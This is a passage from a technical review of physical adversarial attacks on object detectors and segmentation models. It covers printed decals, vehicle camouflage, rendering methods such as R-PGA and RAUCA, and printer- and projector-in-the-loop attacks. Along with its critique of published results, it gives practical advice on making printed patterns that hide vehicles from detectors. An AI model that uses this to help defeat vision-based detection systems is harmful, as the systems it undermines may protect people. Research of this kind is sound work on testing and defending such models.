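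Limits on colour and detail can still greatly weaken an attack when they are combined with other constraints. With a 1.2 m decal, the attack rate on SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% for an unconstrained pattern to 0.1% when the researchers limited the detail and colours, encouraged smooth areas and required the decal to resemble a cargo marking. The test added all these constraints at once, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the colour limits.

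Rounding to printable colours can also make the optimisation fail. When the researchers attacked UPerNet-Swin-T directly, their original method produced a decal that did no better than the unoptimised marking. After they let the optimiser choose a printable colour for each region and changed the attack's objective, the net effect was 5.6 points. A weak result under a printability constraint may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a lack of good printable patterns.

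### Which colours matter

The gains may come from duller colours forcing the optimiser to use broad, simple shapes, which survive the loss of detail. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on SegFormer-B0 with further decals that differed only in their colours. For comparison, runs of the same optimisation with three different seeds typically differed by about 0.018.

- Vividness made little difference above a certain level. With eight colours, the attack rate was 0.151 at the measured chroma of 32.8, and 0.146 and 0.142 at 47.7 and 58.6. It fell to 0.103 at a chroma of 16.4.
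- The number of colours had no consistent effect. With 3, 5, 8, 16 and 32 colours, the rates were 0.110, 0.119, 0.151, 0.107 and 0.126.
- Hue made the biggest difference. Three sets with the same number of colours as the measured one and the same intended lightness and chroma, but random hues, scored 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136.

The hypothesis about duller colours therefore fails, and Shrestha and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Their results suggest that attackers should measure the actual colours, because the number and vividness of a printer's colours are poor predictors of how well an attack will work. But the results also weaken the case that using a measured gamut in itself helps an attack, since the printer may have offered eight hues that happened to suit SegFormer-B0. The researchers optimised each set only once and tested it against one model, so only the largest differences are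 reliable.

All of these comparisons are digital. The simulation left the generic colours unchanged, although the decal's median colour was 8.0 CIEDE2000 units from the nearest colour the printer could make. Printing would shift those colours but should not shift the measured ones, so the main benefit of measurement should appear when the decals are printed.

### The printed decals

Shrestha and colleagues printed only the decal with measured colours. They made it at reduced scale, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it from the same position, giving 24 pairs under three kinds of light. A small object photographed up close can look the same size in an image as a large one far away, so they used the known length of each model to work out the equivalent altitude. For 21 of the pairs, it fell within the simulated range.

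RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the decal, and in all 21 with it. With no successes in 21 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is:

$$1-0.05^{1/21}=0.133$$

The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, so the test can't distinguish a decal that lost all its strength from one that lost none. The one success came from a closer photograph, outside the simulated range, in which the detector's confidence fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Within the range, the decal reduced confidence by 0.024 on average, but by only 0.003 when one camera position is excluded.

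The test also used the kind of model for which the measured colours had shown no advantage. The gains in the simulation were on segmentation models, but the researchers couldn't test those on the photographs because only 5 of the 24 without a decal gave a good enough outline of the vehicle for an attack to count. Since they never printed the decal with generic colours, the experiment provides no evidence on whether measuring the gamut helps an attack keep more of its strength when printed. To find out, they would have to print both decals, photograph them side by side with an unoptimised one, and compare how much strength each loses.

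### Measuring gloss, roughness and translucency

A colour chart measures how much light a print reflects diffusely, but the shine on a boat's hull depends on other properties. A gloss meter gives one number, which is enough to compare two varnishes but doesn't fully describe how the highlight spreads. A BRDF measurement records the reflected light for many lamp and camera positions, and these data are used to fit the parameters of a reflection model, such as albedo and roughness.

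An attacker can roughly measure the width of a material's highlight with only a lamp, a camera and a printed black patch, using the highlight formula from the earlier section. Suppose the patch has an albedo of 0.05, and brightness is scaled so that a perfectly white matte surface has a brightness of 1. With the lamp next to the camera and both straight in front, the patch has a brightness of 0.30. The attacker then tilts the patch until the highlight disappears and corrects for the angle, which gives a brightness of 0.05. The highlight therefore adds 0.25. By the formula, this equals $0.01/a^2$, so the width parameter $a$ is 0.2. An attacker who had guessed 0.1 would have simulated a highlight four times too strong and half as wide.

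This estimate assumes a small lamp and a surface that, like most plastics, reflects 4% of the light that hits it head-on. A 3D print would need several samples, because the printer can leave its top and sides with different finishes.

Some attacks already estimate material properties from photographs. Lou and colleagues photograph the target car from many angles and recover its albedo, roughness and metalness (how much it reflects like a metal) before they design the camouflage. They then optimise only the albedo, so that the pattern doesn't include the lighting in the photographs. But these values describe the car before the attack, and the roughness of the original paint no longer applies if the attacker covers it with a matte film. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* also uses a BRDF, and any renderer that uses one needs values for the finished surface, which the attacker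 has to measure or assume.

An attacker can also measure translucency, as Elek and colleagues did with thin slices of resin, but this is only worthwhile for small objects photographed up close. One pixel of the drone photographs covers about 56 mm, so if the material blurred the decal by a fraction of a millimetre, the photographs would not visibly change.

A brief search found no adversarial study that measured the BRDF, gloss or translucency of its finished object and tested whether doing so made the attack stronger. The case for measuring these properties therefore depends on physics and on success in other fields, mainly 3D printing and computer graphics. A fairly simple test would be to optimise one texture with a guessed roughness and another with the measured one, print both in the same material, and photograph them with a control under the same lamp. The scale models in the drone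 study can't replace this test because, as Shrestha and colleagues point out, shrinking an object preserves viewing angles but not the way its surface responds to light.

### What a measurement can't cover

A chart records a single print, and the next print may use a new batch of ink, a different sheet of film or a cleaner nozzle. Shrestha and colleagues describe printing and scanning one chart, which gives them the total shift $b+v$ but not how much of it will repeat. Printing the same chart five times would give an estimate of $\sigma$ for every colour. The attacker could then randomise over the measured variation instead of a guess, such as the 30% either way that Athalye and colleagues used.

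Prints also change after the measurement. Sunlight fades inks, and dirt and scratches dull a glossy surface. A decal on a truck may look quite different after a summer outdoors, and a correction based on the fresh print would then be partly wrong. The same brief search found no adversarial study that measured how much prints vary or how they age. An attacker could measure ageing by leaving a chart outside and scanning it every few weeks, but the result would apply only to similar climates.

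The light at the scene is harder to measure, because the attacker often doesn't know where the object will end up. Even a perfect colour map made from a scanned chart becomes less accurate under a light that differs from the scanner's lamp. An attacker who knows the room can photograph the chart there, as Huang and colleagues did with their board. Otherwise, the attacker has to randomise over the light, even if they have measured the printer perfectly.

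## The case for physically based rendering

An attacker who can't measure the light at the scene can still calculate how different lighting would change the object's appearance. Supporters of physically based rendering argue that attacks fail in the real world because the optimiser worked on unrealistic images. If a simulated boat's cabin casts no shadow, the optimiser may put its most useful colours on the part of the deck that a real cabin would shade. A renderer that calculates blocked light, highlights and reflections would penalise that choice before the attacker prints anything.

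Lou and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the distributions of rendered images and real photographs. They attribute it to synthetic scenes, lighting that renderers ignore or idealise, and missing material properties. Randomisation widens the simulated distribution until it covers most real photographs, while better rendering moves it closer to them. If better rendering works, the attacker can randomise over narrower ranges, and the pattern doesn't have to survive conditions that never occur.

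Researchers have combined realistic images with the gradients that the optimiser needs in several ways, mostly to hide cars from object detectors.

### Ways to light the pattern

*RAUCA* keeps a simple renderer and adds the light afterwards. The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer draws the patterned car under its own lamp. A neural network then receives an image of a white car in the same pose in CARLA, where the scene's sun, fog and shadows already show on the white panels. The network converts this image into two maps, $A$ and $B$, and the software applies them to each pixel $i$ of the rendered car:

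$$y_i = A_i\,x_i + B_i$$

This is the brightness change that EOT applies, except that every pixel has its own factor $A$ and shift $B$. A shadow edge across the bonnet is a line where $A$ drops from 1 to 0.2, which a single factor and shift for the whole image could not produce. Fog lowers $A$ and raises $B$. With $A$ = 0.3 and $B$ = 0.5, a black patch of 0.05 becomes 0.52 and a white patch of 0.8 becomes 0.74, so most of the pattern's contrast disappears.

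The researchers trained the network on 69,120 CARLA images of single-coloured cars, covering four sun heights and four fog densities, so it can only reproduce light that CARLA simulates. The maps also depend on the white car, not the pattern, so they can't show a red door tinting the mirror beside it. The same group's follow-up, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), changed the simulated surface from car paint to a sticker-like material, because the group attaches its real camouflage as stickers.

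In FPA, Li and colleagues randomise the light and material inside the renderer, so a change in the light affects each panel according to its angle, but the car's parts cast no shadows on each other. In the 2026 journal version, they create the texture with a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise, and penalise colours that are hard to print. They tested it on a 1:24 model car and found that making the pattern less conspicuous weakened the attack.

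In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used two renderers for PAV-Camou. CARLA's physically based renderer produced the street, the windows and the uncovered bodywork. PyTorch3D, a simpler differentiable renderer, drew only the patterned parts, which were pasted into the CARLA image after random changes in brightness and contrast. The images look more realistic, but the adversarial texture still comes from the simpler renderer, so if the CARLA street is in shadow, the pattern darkens to match only by chance.

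In UNDREAM, Phute and colleagues use Unreal Engine 5 to render realistic images and Mitsuba, a differentiable ray tracer, to compute gradients. Unreal Engine renders the scene with the current texture, and the attacked model makes its prediction from that image. The software calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and passes the result to Mitsuba, which works out how to change the texture. The new texture then goes back into Unreal Engine for the next round.

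The prediction in UNDREAM includes everything Unreal Engine simulates, but the gradient depends on how well Mitsuba's rendering matches Unreal's. Phute and colleagues describe copying the positions and rotations of the camera and object into Mitsuba, but they don't describe copying the lamps. Suppose one spot on the boat is in full sun in one frame and receives 20% of that light in another. Brightening its pixel would lower the loss by 1 unit in the sunny frame and raise it by 2 units in the shaded one. The correct gradient for the texture is −1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6, so the optimiser should brighten the spot. A renderer that leaves out the shadow gives −1 + 2 = +1, so the optimiser darkens it instead.

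In the simulator, UNDREAM's strongest attack reduced the classification accuracy of DETR, normally an object detector, from 100% to 9.5%. The detection score fell from 100 to 14.3, although the paper's text gives 6.9, which doesn't appear in its results. Phute and colleagues didn't print any of the textures or measure how much better they were than textures optimised outside the simulator.

### Separating paint from light in R-PGA

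R-PGA (Lou et al., March 2026) uses one renderer both to light the pattern realistically and to compute gradients. It reconstructs the target from images with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids. The renderer blends the ellipsoids along each line of sight. If the front one has an opacity of 0.7, it supplies 70% of the pixel's colour, and those behind it share the remaining 30%.

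Ordinary Gaussian splatting gives each ellipsoid a colour that changes with the viewing direction, which reproduces highlights without simulating lighting. This is a flaw for an attack because the optimiser can make a spot on a car door red from the front and green from the side, which no sticker can do. Lou and colleagues ran into this problem with PGA, their earlier version of the method.

In R-PGA, each ellipsoid instead has an albedo, a roughness, a surface normal and a metallic value. The renderer uses these in the rendering equation to calculate the ellipsoid's colour. Most of the light comes from an environment map, a panoramic image that records how much light arrives from each direction. Replacing the map relights the car, for example from noon to dusk. The renderer also approximates light bounced off other surfaces and accounts for blocked light. The optimiser changes only the albedo,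 so the pattern's paint does not change with viewing direction.

This works only if the method separates the materials correctly. In the usual form of these reflection models, a surface with metallic value $m$ reflects only a share $1-m$ of its albedo diffusely. If the method mistakenly assigned a plastic panel a metallic value of 0.5, the simulation would halve the diffuse contrast of any pattern on it. The separation is also ambiguous, for the same reason that a photograph can't show whether a print is yellowish or lit by a warm bulb. When Lou and colleagues tried it on whole scenes, the reconstruction collapsed because the images covered the edges of each scene from too few directions.

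They therefore reconstructed only the car and used an image-translation model to alter the original background to match each new environment map, a combination they call hybrid rendering. They trained the model on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images showing 18 vehicles in five kinds of weather. The altered streets look plausible next to the relit car, but they reproduce CARLA's version of dusk or an overcast sky.

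The remaining component samples difficult conditions more often. The software divides the camera's height, direction and distance, together with the environment maps, into bins. Each bin $i$ has a difficulty score $s_i$. After every sample, the score moves halfway towards the current loss $L_i$, and the scores set the probability $P_i$ of drawing each bin next:

$$s_i \leftarrow 0.5\,s_i + 0.5\,L_i, \qquad P_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

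The loss is the detector's confidence in the box that best matches the car, so a high loss means the attack failed. Each bin's score starts at 10. After one sample, a bin's score falls to between 5 and 5.5 if the loss is between 0 and 1. An unsampled bin is then roughly 100 times as likely to be sampled next. After ten samples, the starting value contributes only about 0.01, and the score reflects recent losses.

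Lou and colleagues prove that this sampling follows the gradient of $\ln\sum_i e^{L_i}$, a smooth upper bound on the highest loss. The proof uses current losses but the software uses running averages, so the result is only approximate in practice. How strongly the sampling favors hard bins also depends on the scale of the loss. If each loss is the confidence in one image, between 0 and 1, the hardest bin eventually comes up at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest, which is a mild correction to EOT. If the software first adds up the confidences of the eight images in a batch, the ratio could reach about 3,000.

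### What realism adds in simulation

*RAUCA* contains the clearest simulated test of realism, because the researchers changed the renderer and the training images separately. They optimised four camouflages and measured the AP@0.5 of YOLOv3, the detector that many of these attacks target:

| Images used for optimisation | Simple renderer | Renderer with learned light |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
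| Sixteen kinds of weather | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The simple renderer produced camouflages no better than a random pattern, which scored 0.62 against 0.70 for the unpatterned car. Adding weather helped only when the renderer could show it on the car. The researchers suggest that, with the simple renderer, the weather changed the background but not the car, which made the combined image less realistic.

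This supports the argument that the optimiser needs realistic images, though the test ran in CARLA, which also produced the light network's training images.

The R-PGA experiments have the same limitation. To compare their method fairly with others that depend on CARLA, Lou and colleagues reconstructed the car from CARLA images instead of real photographs. They then tested each camouflage on 4,320 CARLA images with six kinds of weather, four distances and ten camera heights. The table shows the AP@0.5 of YOLOv3, which they attacked directly, and the average over six detectors.

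| Camouflage | YOLOv3 | Average of six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.613 |
| R-PGA, complete | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| R-PGA without relighting | 0.082 | 0.126 |
| R-PGA without hybrid rendering | 0.068 | 0.107 |
| R-PGA without hard sampling | 0.065 | 0.097 |
| RAUCA-E2E, the strongest rival on average | 0.112 | 0.133 |

RAUCA-E2E is Zhou and colleagues' improved method. The printed averages for the clean car and most rival methods are slightly lower than the mean of their six scores. Recalculating the averages gives 0.140 for RAUCA-E2E and 0.630 for the clean car, and doesn't change the ranking.

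Relighting made the biggest difference of the three components, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the total reduction in average AP. R-PGA was still slightly stronger than RAUCA-E2E without it, so much of R-PGA's lead over other methods must come from the rest of the system, such as the reconstruction, loss and sampling. Lou and colleagues report one result per version, so the smaller differences could partly reflect chance. The complete camouflage left 83% of the clean car's AP on DINO and 72% on GLIP, two newer detectors.

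### Printed camouflage on a model car

Lou and colleagues printed R-PGA and five rival camouflages as stickers and put them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They photographed the model from all sides, with the camera 30 or 60 degrees above the horizontal and 20 to 50 cm away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 m from a real car. They took about 1,200 images per method under strong, normal and low light, and tested them only on YOLOv3. R-PGA reduced AP@0.5 from 0.913 to 0.284, averaged over the three light levels.

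The simulated and physical scores aren't directly comparable, because the simulated images were so hard that even the clean car scored only 0.525. Subtracting the control, as in the definition of the fabrication gap, gives R-PGA a net effect of 0.50 in simulation and 0.63 in print. By this measure the camouflage seems stronger in print, mainly because the clean car started with a higher AP in the physical test.

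The share of the clean car's AP that survives each attack corrects for this. A lower share means a stronger attack.

| Camouflage | AP in simulation | Share surviving | AP on the model car | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 4% | 0.284 | 31% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 21% | 0.345 | 38% |
| GCAC | 0.121 | 23% | 0.562 | 62% |
| GRAC | 0.152 | 29% | 0.627 | 69% |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 37% | 0.328 | 36% |
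| DTA | 0.346 | 66% | 0.833 | 91% |

R-PGA is the strongest in both tests, but the order behind it changes. ACTIVE rises from fifth place to second. GCAC is 2 percentage points behind RAUCA-E2E in simulation and 24 points behind on the model car. PGA, the second-strongest against YOLOv3 in simulation at 0.032, wasn't tested physically.

These shares don't measure how much strength each attack lost through printing, because the two test sets also differ in viewpoint, distance, light, background and the car's scale. Lou and colleagues also don't say whether they optimised the printed version of R-PGA on photographs of the model car or on CARLA images.

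The simulated scores also have a labelling problem. Another table in the paper, about newer detectors, repeats the YOLOv3 scores but swaps those of ACTIVE and DTA and rotates those of RAUCA-E2E, GCAC and GRAC. With those labels, ACTIVE would go from 66% in simulation to 36% on the model car, and GRAC from 21% to 69%. The labels used above are more plausible because they agree better with the results on the other detectors. For example, ACTIVE also beats DTA on all five other detectors in the main simulated comparison.

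The results for each kind of light test the claim about realism more directly:

| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 |
| GRAC | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 |

In normal light, R-PGA, RAUCA-E2E, GCAC and ACTIVE are within 0.06 of each other. They differ more in strong and low light, where GCAC loses most of its effect. This pattern would be expected if modelling the light matters, but R-PGA, which relights the car during optimisation, was also weakest in low light, and its AP varied more across the three lights than ACTIVE's did (by 0.18 against 0.15). According to Lou and colleagues, GRAC also models how light interacts with the car, and it did poorly in both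 strong and low light. The methods differ in loss function, sampling and texture mapping as well as renderer, so we can't tell from the table how much the lighting contributed.

Physical results also vary between studies. On YOLOv3, ACTIVE's camouflage left 30% of the clean car's AP in the physical test in *RAUCA*, 49% in the test by Zhou and colleagues and 36% in the test by Lou and colleagues. That 19-point spread is much larger than R-PGA's 5-point lead over ACTIVE. Zhou and colleagues found RAUCA-E2E clearly stronger than ACTIVE, with 35% of AP left against 49%, but Lou and colleagues found it slightly weaker. In each study, the researchers' own method performed best.

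### A physical test of realism alone

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of realistic images on a printed camouflage. They optimised three camouflages against Faster R-CNN, stuck flat prints of them to a 3D-printed 1:20 Chevrolet Impala, and filmed the car on a turntable at two camera heights. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found the car, so lower is better for the attacker.

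| Detector | Unpatterned car | Complete PAV-Camou | Without CARLA's rendering | Without the mapping correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5% | 1.1% | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| SSD | 84.1% | 70.5% | 77.3% | 81.8% |
| DETR | 80.7% | 20.5% | 39.8% | 47.7% |
| DINO | 58.0% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| DDQ | 78.4% | 14.8% | 28.4% | 23.9% |

The best physical evidence for the rendering argument is that the pattern optimised on more realistic images was stronger against all six detectors, by about 30 percentage points on average. Against Faster R-CNN, the pattern optimised with only the simple renderer lost more than half its effect.

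However, the step adds realistic surroundings without changing the light on the pattern, because PyTorch3D drew the patterned parts in both versions. The gain could come from CARLA's varied street backgrounds or from more realistic windows and wheels, so it isn't evidence that simulating shadows or highlights on the pattern helps.

The result in the last column concerns geometry, not light. Wrapping a flat texture around a curved car distorts it, so Liu and colleagues adjusted the mapping by hand until the distortion was small. Leaving out that correction weakened the camouflage about as much as removing CARLA's rendering. For a sticker, accurate geometry may be as important as realistic images.

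The sizes of these effects are uncertain. All the published rates are multiples of 1/88, which suggests that the researchers sampled 88 frames per camouflage. Neighbouring frames look alike, so they provide less evidence than 88 independent photographs. The researchers appear to have optimised and printed each version once. When the pattern was optimised without CARLA's rendering, YOLOv3 found the patterned car more often than the unpatterned one, so that pattern may have been unusually poor.

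Liu and colleagues also compared PAV-Camou with older camouflages. Several of these had no flat map to print from, so the team printed renderings of the older camouflages and cut out the patterned areas. This may have distorted the older patterns, so the comparison partly reflects how well each pattern could be made into a sticker.

### Light that bounces

Global illumination is rendering that includes light reflected from one surface onto another. R-PGA approximates it, and the images in UNDREAM include it because Unreal Engine 5 has a global-illumination system. Lou and colleagues also describe *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Camouflage for Object Detection via Differentiable Rendering and Style Learning* (2025), which uses global illumination to model how light interacts with the camouflage, but they didn't include it in their comparison. Neither they nor Phute and colleagues tested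 a version that lacked only the reflected light, so their results can't show whether that light helps.

The importance of reflected light depends on the object's shape. A car door receives light from the road, but this light doesn't depend on the pattern, and a map like RAUCA's can include it. Light that travels from one part of the pattern to another is harder to handle. If 5% of the light on a bonnet came from a nearby patterned panel, repainting that panel from black to white would change the bonnet's brightness by about 5%, well within the changes that EOT already covers. On a toy boat, a tall cabin wall can fill half of the directions from which light reaches the deck just in front of it. If the wall and its surroundings were about equally bright, repainting the wall from white to black would remove about half of the deck's light. Simulating light between parts of the pattern probably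 makes little difference for cars, but it could matter a lot for objects with deep corners.

### A second renderer in place of a physical test

Printing and photographing every candidate is slow, so researchers often optimise a pattern in one renderer and test it in another. Lou and colleagues, for example, optimised a pattern with Gaussian splatting and tested it in CARLA. A second renderer can reveal that a pattern exploits a quirk of the first. It also lets researchers produce thousands of images with exactly controlled light and test each camouflage under identical conditions.

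The test is weaker if the renderers aren't independent. R-PGA reconstructed its car from CARLA images, and RAUCA trained its light network on CARLA images. A good score in CARLA therefore partly reflects how well the method imitated CARLA. UNDREAM doesn't test transfer, because it uses Unreal Engine images for both optimisation and scoring.

Evidence is mixed on how well such tests predict physical results. In both *RAUCA* and the follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, the simulated tests ranked the camouflages in the same order as the physical ones. Lou and colleagues printed six camouflages, and the rank correlation between their simulated and physical results is 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It would be 0.26 using the alternative labels in their other table. Six camouflages are too few to estimate a correlation well, and rankings are easier to predict when they include some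 very weak attacks.

Differences in strength transfer less reliably than rankings. Zhou and colleagues improved the original RAUCA with better texture mapping, more varied views and weather, a sticker-like surface and random changes to the finished image. In simulated weather that was not used to optimise either version, these changes cut average AP by about half, from 0.171 to 0.084. In photographs of 1:12 model cars, they cut it by only about 6%, from 0.477 to 0.448. The improved version's lead over ACTIVE also shrank, from 0.146 in simulation to 0.049 in the photographs.

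Part of that difference may come from how the researchers chose their physical photographs. The original *RAUCA* study found the opposite, with almost every camouflage stronger on the model car than in simulation. The researchers suggest that the camera positions in their photographs were easier to attack. Although RAUCA had trained on fog, ACTIVE and DTA were slightly stronger in photographs that used a smoke machine, with AP scores of 0.163 and 0.158 against RAUCA's 0.200. The researchers note that they couldn't keep the smoke density constant.

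Even patterns from the same system can lose different amounts of strength. Liu and colleagues printed a second version of PAV-Camou with a more natural-looking pattern. Against Faster R-CNN, the standard pattern left 10% of the clean car's score in simulation and 11% on the model car. The natural-looking one left 42% in simulation and 79% on the model car. The simulation and model-car scores measure different things (precision and the share of frames with a detection). But this is true for both patterns, so it doesn't explain why only the natural-looking one lost most of its strength, a loss the simulation did not predict.

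A more useful substitute would be a second renderer that was not used in the optimisation, with material values measured from the finished surface. The attacker could also apply the printer's measured colour shift and blur to the texture before the second rendering, which would include errors that both renderers normally leave out.

### Stickers and full-colour prints

In the physical tests described here, *RAUCA*, Zhou and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Lou and colleagues applied their patterns to model cars as stickers or flat prints. Liu and colleagues used a full-colour resin printer, a Stratasys J850, but only to make the car underneath. Flat prints can still have the wrong colours or gloss, but they should blur a pattern less than full-colour resin does.

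R-PGA's albedo, roughness and metallic values can't describe a full-colour resin print exactly, however accurately the attacker estimates them, because a BRDF leaves out light that spreads inside the material. R-PGA also lets the optimiser choose any albedo from 0 to 1, including blacks and whites that a resin printer can't make.

Translucency matters most for a small resin print photographed up close, and there a renderer would also have to simulate how light spreads inside the resin. The simulation that Elek and colleagues used is too slow for an adversarial optimiser, which might need thousands of runs. A fast learned substitute, like the network by Rittig and colleagues, is therefore probably the most practical way to include translucency.

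## The case for learning from real photographs

The scattering network of Rittig and colleagues learned from simulated prints, so it inherits any errors in the simulation. An attacker could train on photographs of real prints instead. Nobody can write down everything a printer, a lamp and a camera do to a pattern, but a photograph records the combined result. Photographs would also provide data to replace the guessed ranges that Athalye and colleagues randomised over.

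*Breaking the Illusion* offers some support for this view. The researchers added a single coloured lamp to a real scene and trained a network to reproduce its effect by adjusting hue, brightness, contrast and saturation. They report that the network needed all four adjustments and still left an error, which suggests that even one coloured lamp does more than shift an image's colours.

Some attackers optimise the real object, photographing it after every change. Others take photographs beforehand and train a network to imitate the whole process.

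### A printer inside the optimisation

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, put a colour laser printer and a phone inside the optimisation loop. At each step, they printed the current images, photographed the sheet, cropped out the images and passed them to a classifier. The loss therefore came from a real photograph. A printer returns no gradient, so they calculated the gradient for the photograph and applied it directly to the file:

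$$\nabla_x L\big(d(x)\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_p L(p)\Big|_{p=d(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the file, $d$ is everything that happens between the file and the cropped photograph, and $L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise. If brightening a pixel of the photograph would raise the loss, the attacker brightens the same pixel of the file. This shortcut is called a straight-through estimator.

Xu and colleagues tested six images. The classifier recognised five of them when they were printed without changes. The table shows how many it still recognised after a 12-step attack, depending on how far the attack could change each pixel:

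| Largest change, out of 255 | Optimised digitally: file | Optimised digitally: print | Optimised through the printer: file | Optimised through the printer: print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With a limit of 4 or more, the patterns optimised through the printer worked on all six prints but on only half of the files. They had adapted to one printer and one phone. Xu and colleagues took one photograph of each printout, so we don't know whether the patterns would still work with another phone, another lamp or a second print. The sample is also very small, with the same six images in every row.

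The shortcut can change a pixel in the wrong direction when the print blurs neighbouring pixels together. Xu and colleagues argue that the direction is always right, because a brighter pixel in the file gives a brighter pixel in the photograph. But suppose two photographed pixels are $p_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$ and $p_2 = 0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2$, and that brightening $p_1$ by one unit raises the loss by 1 while brightening $p_2$ by one unit lowers it by 2. The shortcut would brighten $x_1$ to raise the loss, but each unit of brightening actually changes the loss by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. Paper probably blurs too little for this to matter much, but translucent resin could cause many such errors in a fine pattern.

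The experiment took 113 printouts. A single 12-step run needs 13, including one for the random starting pattern.

### PAPLA

A projector can change a pattern almost instantly and uses no paper. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, use one in a method called PAPLA, which projects a patch onto the object, photographs the scene, updates the patch using the photograph, and repeats. The update rule comes from an existing digital attack, either DPatch or NAP. When the optimisation ends, the projector keeps showing the final patch.

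Biton and colleagues first measured the loss of strength in printing that they wanted to avoid. They optimised patches digitally for five objects and two detectors, then printed them on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted into the image and 0.90 with the printed patch. The printed patches therefore had a bit less than a quarter of the digital effect.

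To find out why, they compared three patch files with their prints, as seen by three cameras. They also photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds to see how much the images varied without any change of pattern. The table averages their results for each camera:

| Camera | File against print: pixels that differ | File against print: largest difference | Unchanged scene: pixels that differ | Unchanged scene: largest difference |
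|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZED2i stereo camera | 99.4% | 214 | 89.5% | 72 |
| iPhone 16 | 99.2% | 212 | 73.6% | 49 |
| YI dash camera | 99.4% | 237 | 71.7% | 103 |

The differences are on a scale of 0 to 255. The 99.34% of pixels that differ between file and print, a figure Biton and colleagues emphasise, means little because it includes pixels that change by a single level, and 78.26% of pixels also differ between two photographs of the same scene. The largest difference is more informative, although a slight misalignment at one sharp edge could produce it. Neither number is a CIEDE2000 colour difference, and the camera and the room's light contribute to both, so the test can't show how much of the error came from the printer.

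PAPLA did much better than the printed patches. These are YOLOv3's confidence scores under the DPatch attack:

| Object | Printed patch, one lens | Projected patch, one lens | Projected patch, higher score of two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Toy car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The last column shows the higher of the scores from the stereo camera's two lenses. The car's score of 0.59 suggests that the patch lost much of its effect when viewed from only slightly to one side. In an outdoor test with NAP, YOLOv4's confidence fell from 0.95 to zero for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign, though the scores fluctuated during the optimisation.

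These results don't show that optimising on the real scene closed the gap, because PAPLA also replaced paper with a projector. Biton and colleagues don't report projecting the digitally optimised patch, which would have separated the effects of the two changes. They also don't include a control with an unoptimised projected pattern, although plain white light from a projector was enough to confuse the small classifier in *Projecting Trouble*.

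The printed patches may also have been an unusually weak baseline. On average, they changed no pixel of the clean object by more than 49 levels, while two photographs of an unchanged scene differed by 75 levels. A colourful sticker should change an image much more than that, so either the measurements aren't comparable or the stickers were very faint. The projected patches changed pixels by up to 219 levels.

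Distance affected the results even more than the projector's brightness. In 81 runs on the toy car, the median fall in confidence was 0.65% at 0.5 m, 16% at 1 m and 77% at 1.5 m. Beyond 1.5 m, the detector couldn't find the car even without a patch, so PAPLA worked best where the detector was already close to failing.

### Why a projected pattern can't replace a printed one

Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, write a photograph as a function of the light and the scene. An adversarial object changes the scene, while a projector changes only the light. For a matte surface with albedo $a$, room light $E$ and projector light $L$, the brightness in one colour channel is:

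$$p = a\,(E + L)$$

A print with albedo $a'$ under the room light alone has brightness $a'E$. To look the same as the projected pattern, it would need:

$$a' = a\left(1+\frac{L}{E}\right)$$

If a white cup has an albedo of 0.8 and the projector doubles the light on it, a print would need an albedo of 1.6 to match, which is impossible because no print can reflect more light than it receives. Biton and colleagues mostly kept the room at 100 lux, and their strongest projector emits 6,000 lumens. Spread over one square metre, that is 6,000 lux, or 60 times the room light, so most bright colours in a PAPLA pattern are probably far too bright for ink to reproduce.

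A projector can't make a cup darker than it already looks under the room light, whereas black ink can. The cup's surface also limits the colours the projector can produce. A blue cup, for example, reflects little red light. With NAP, PAPLA removed all of the detector's confidence on white, light grey and yellow cups, but only 46% on an orange cup and 45% on a blue one.

The cup also keeps its own gloss, so the optimisation never includes the finish of the ink or resin on a manufactured object. PAPLA is therefore a good way to attack a parked car from a fixed position, but it doesn't produce a texture that an attacker could print on a boat. Biton and colleagues recommend printed patches for moving objects and for hollow ones, such as bicycles, that have no surface to project on.

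### Learning how a scene responds to light

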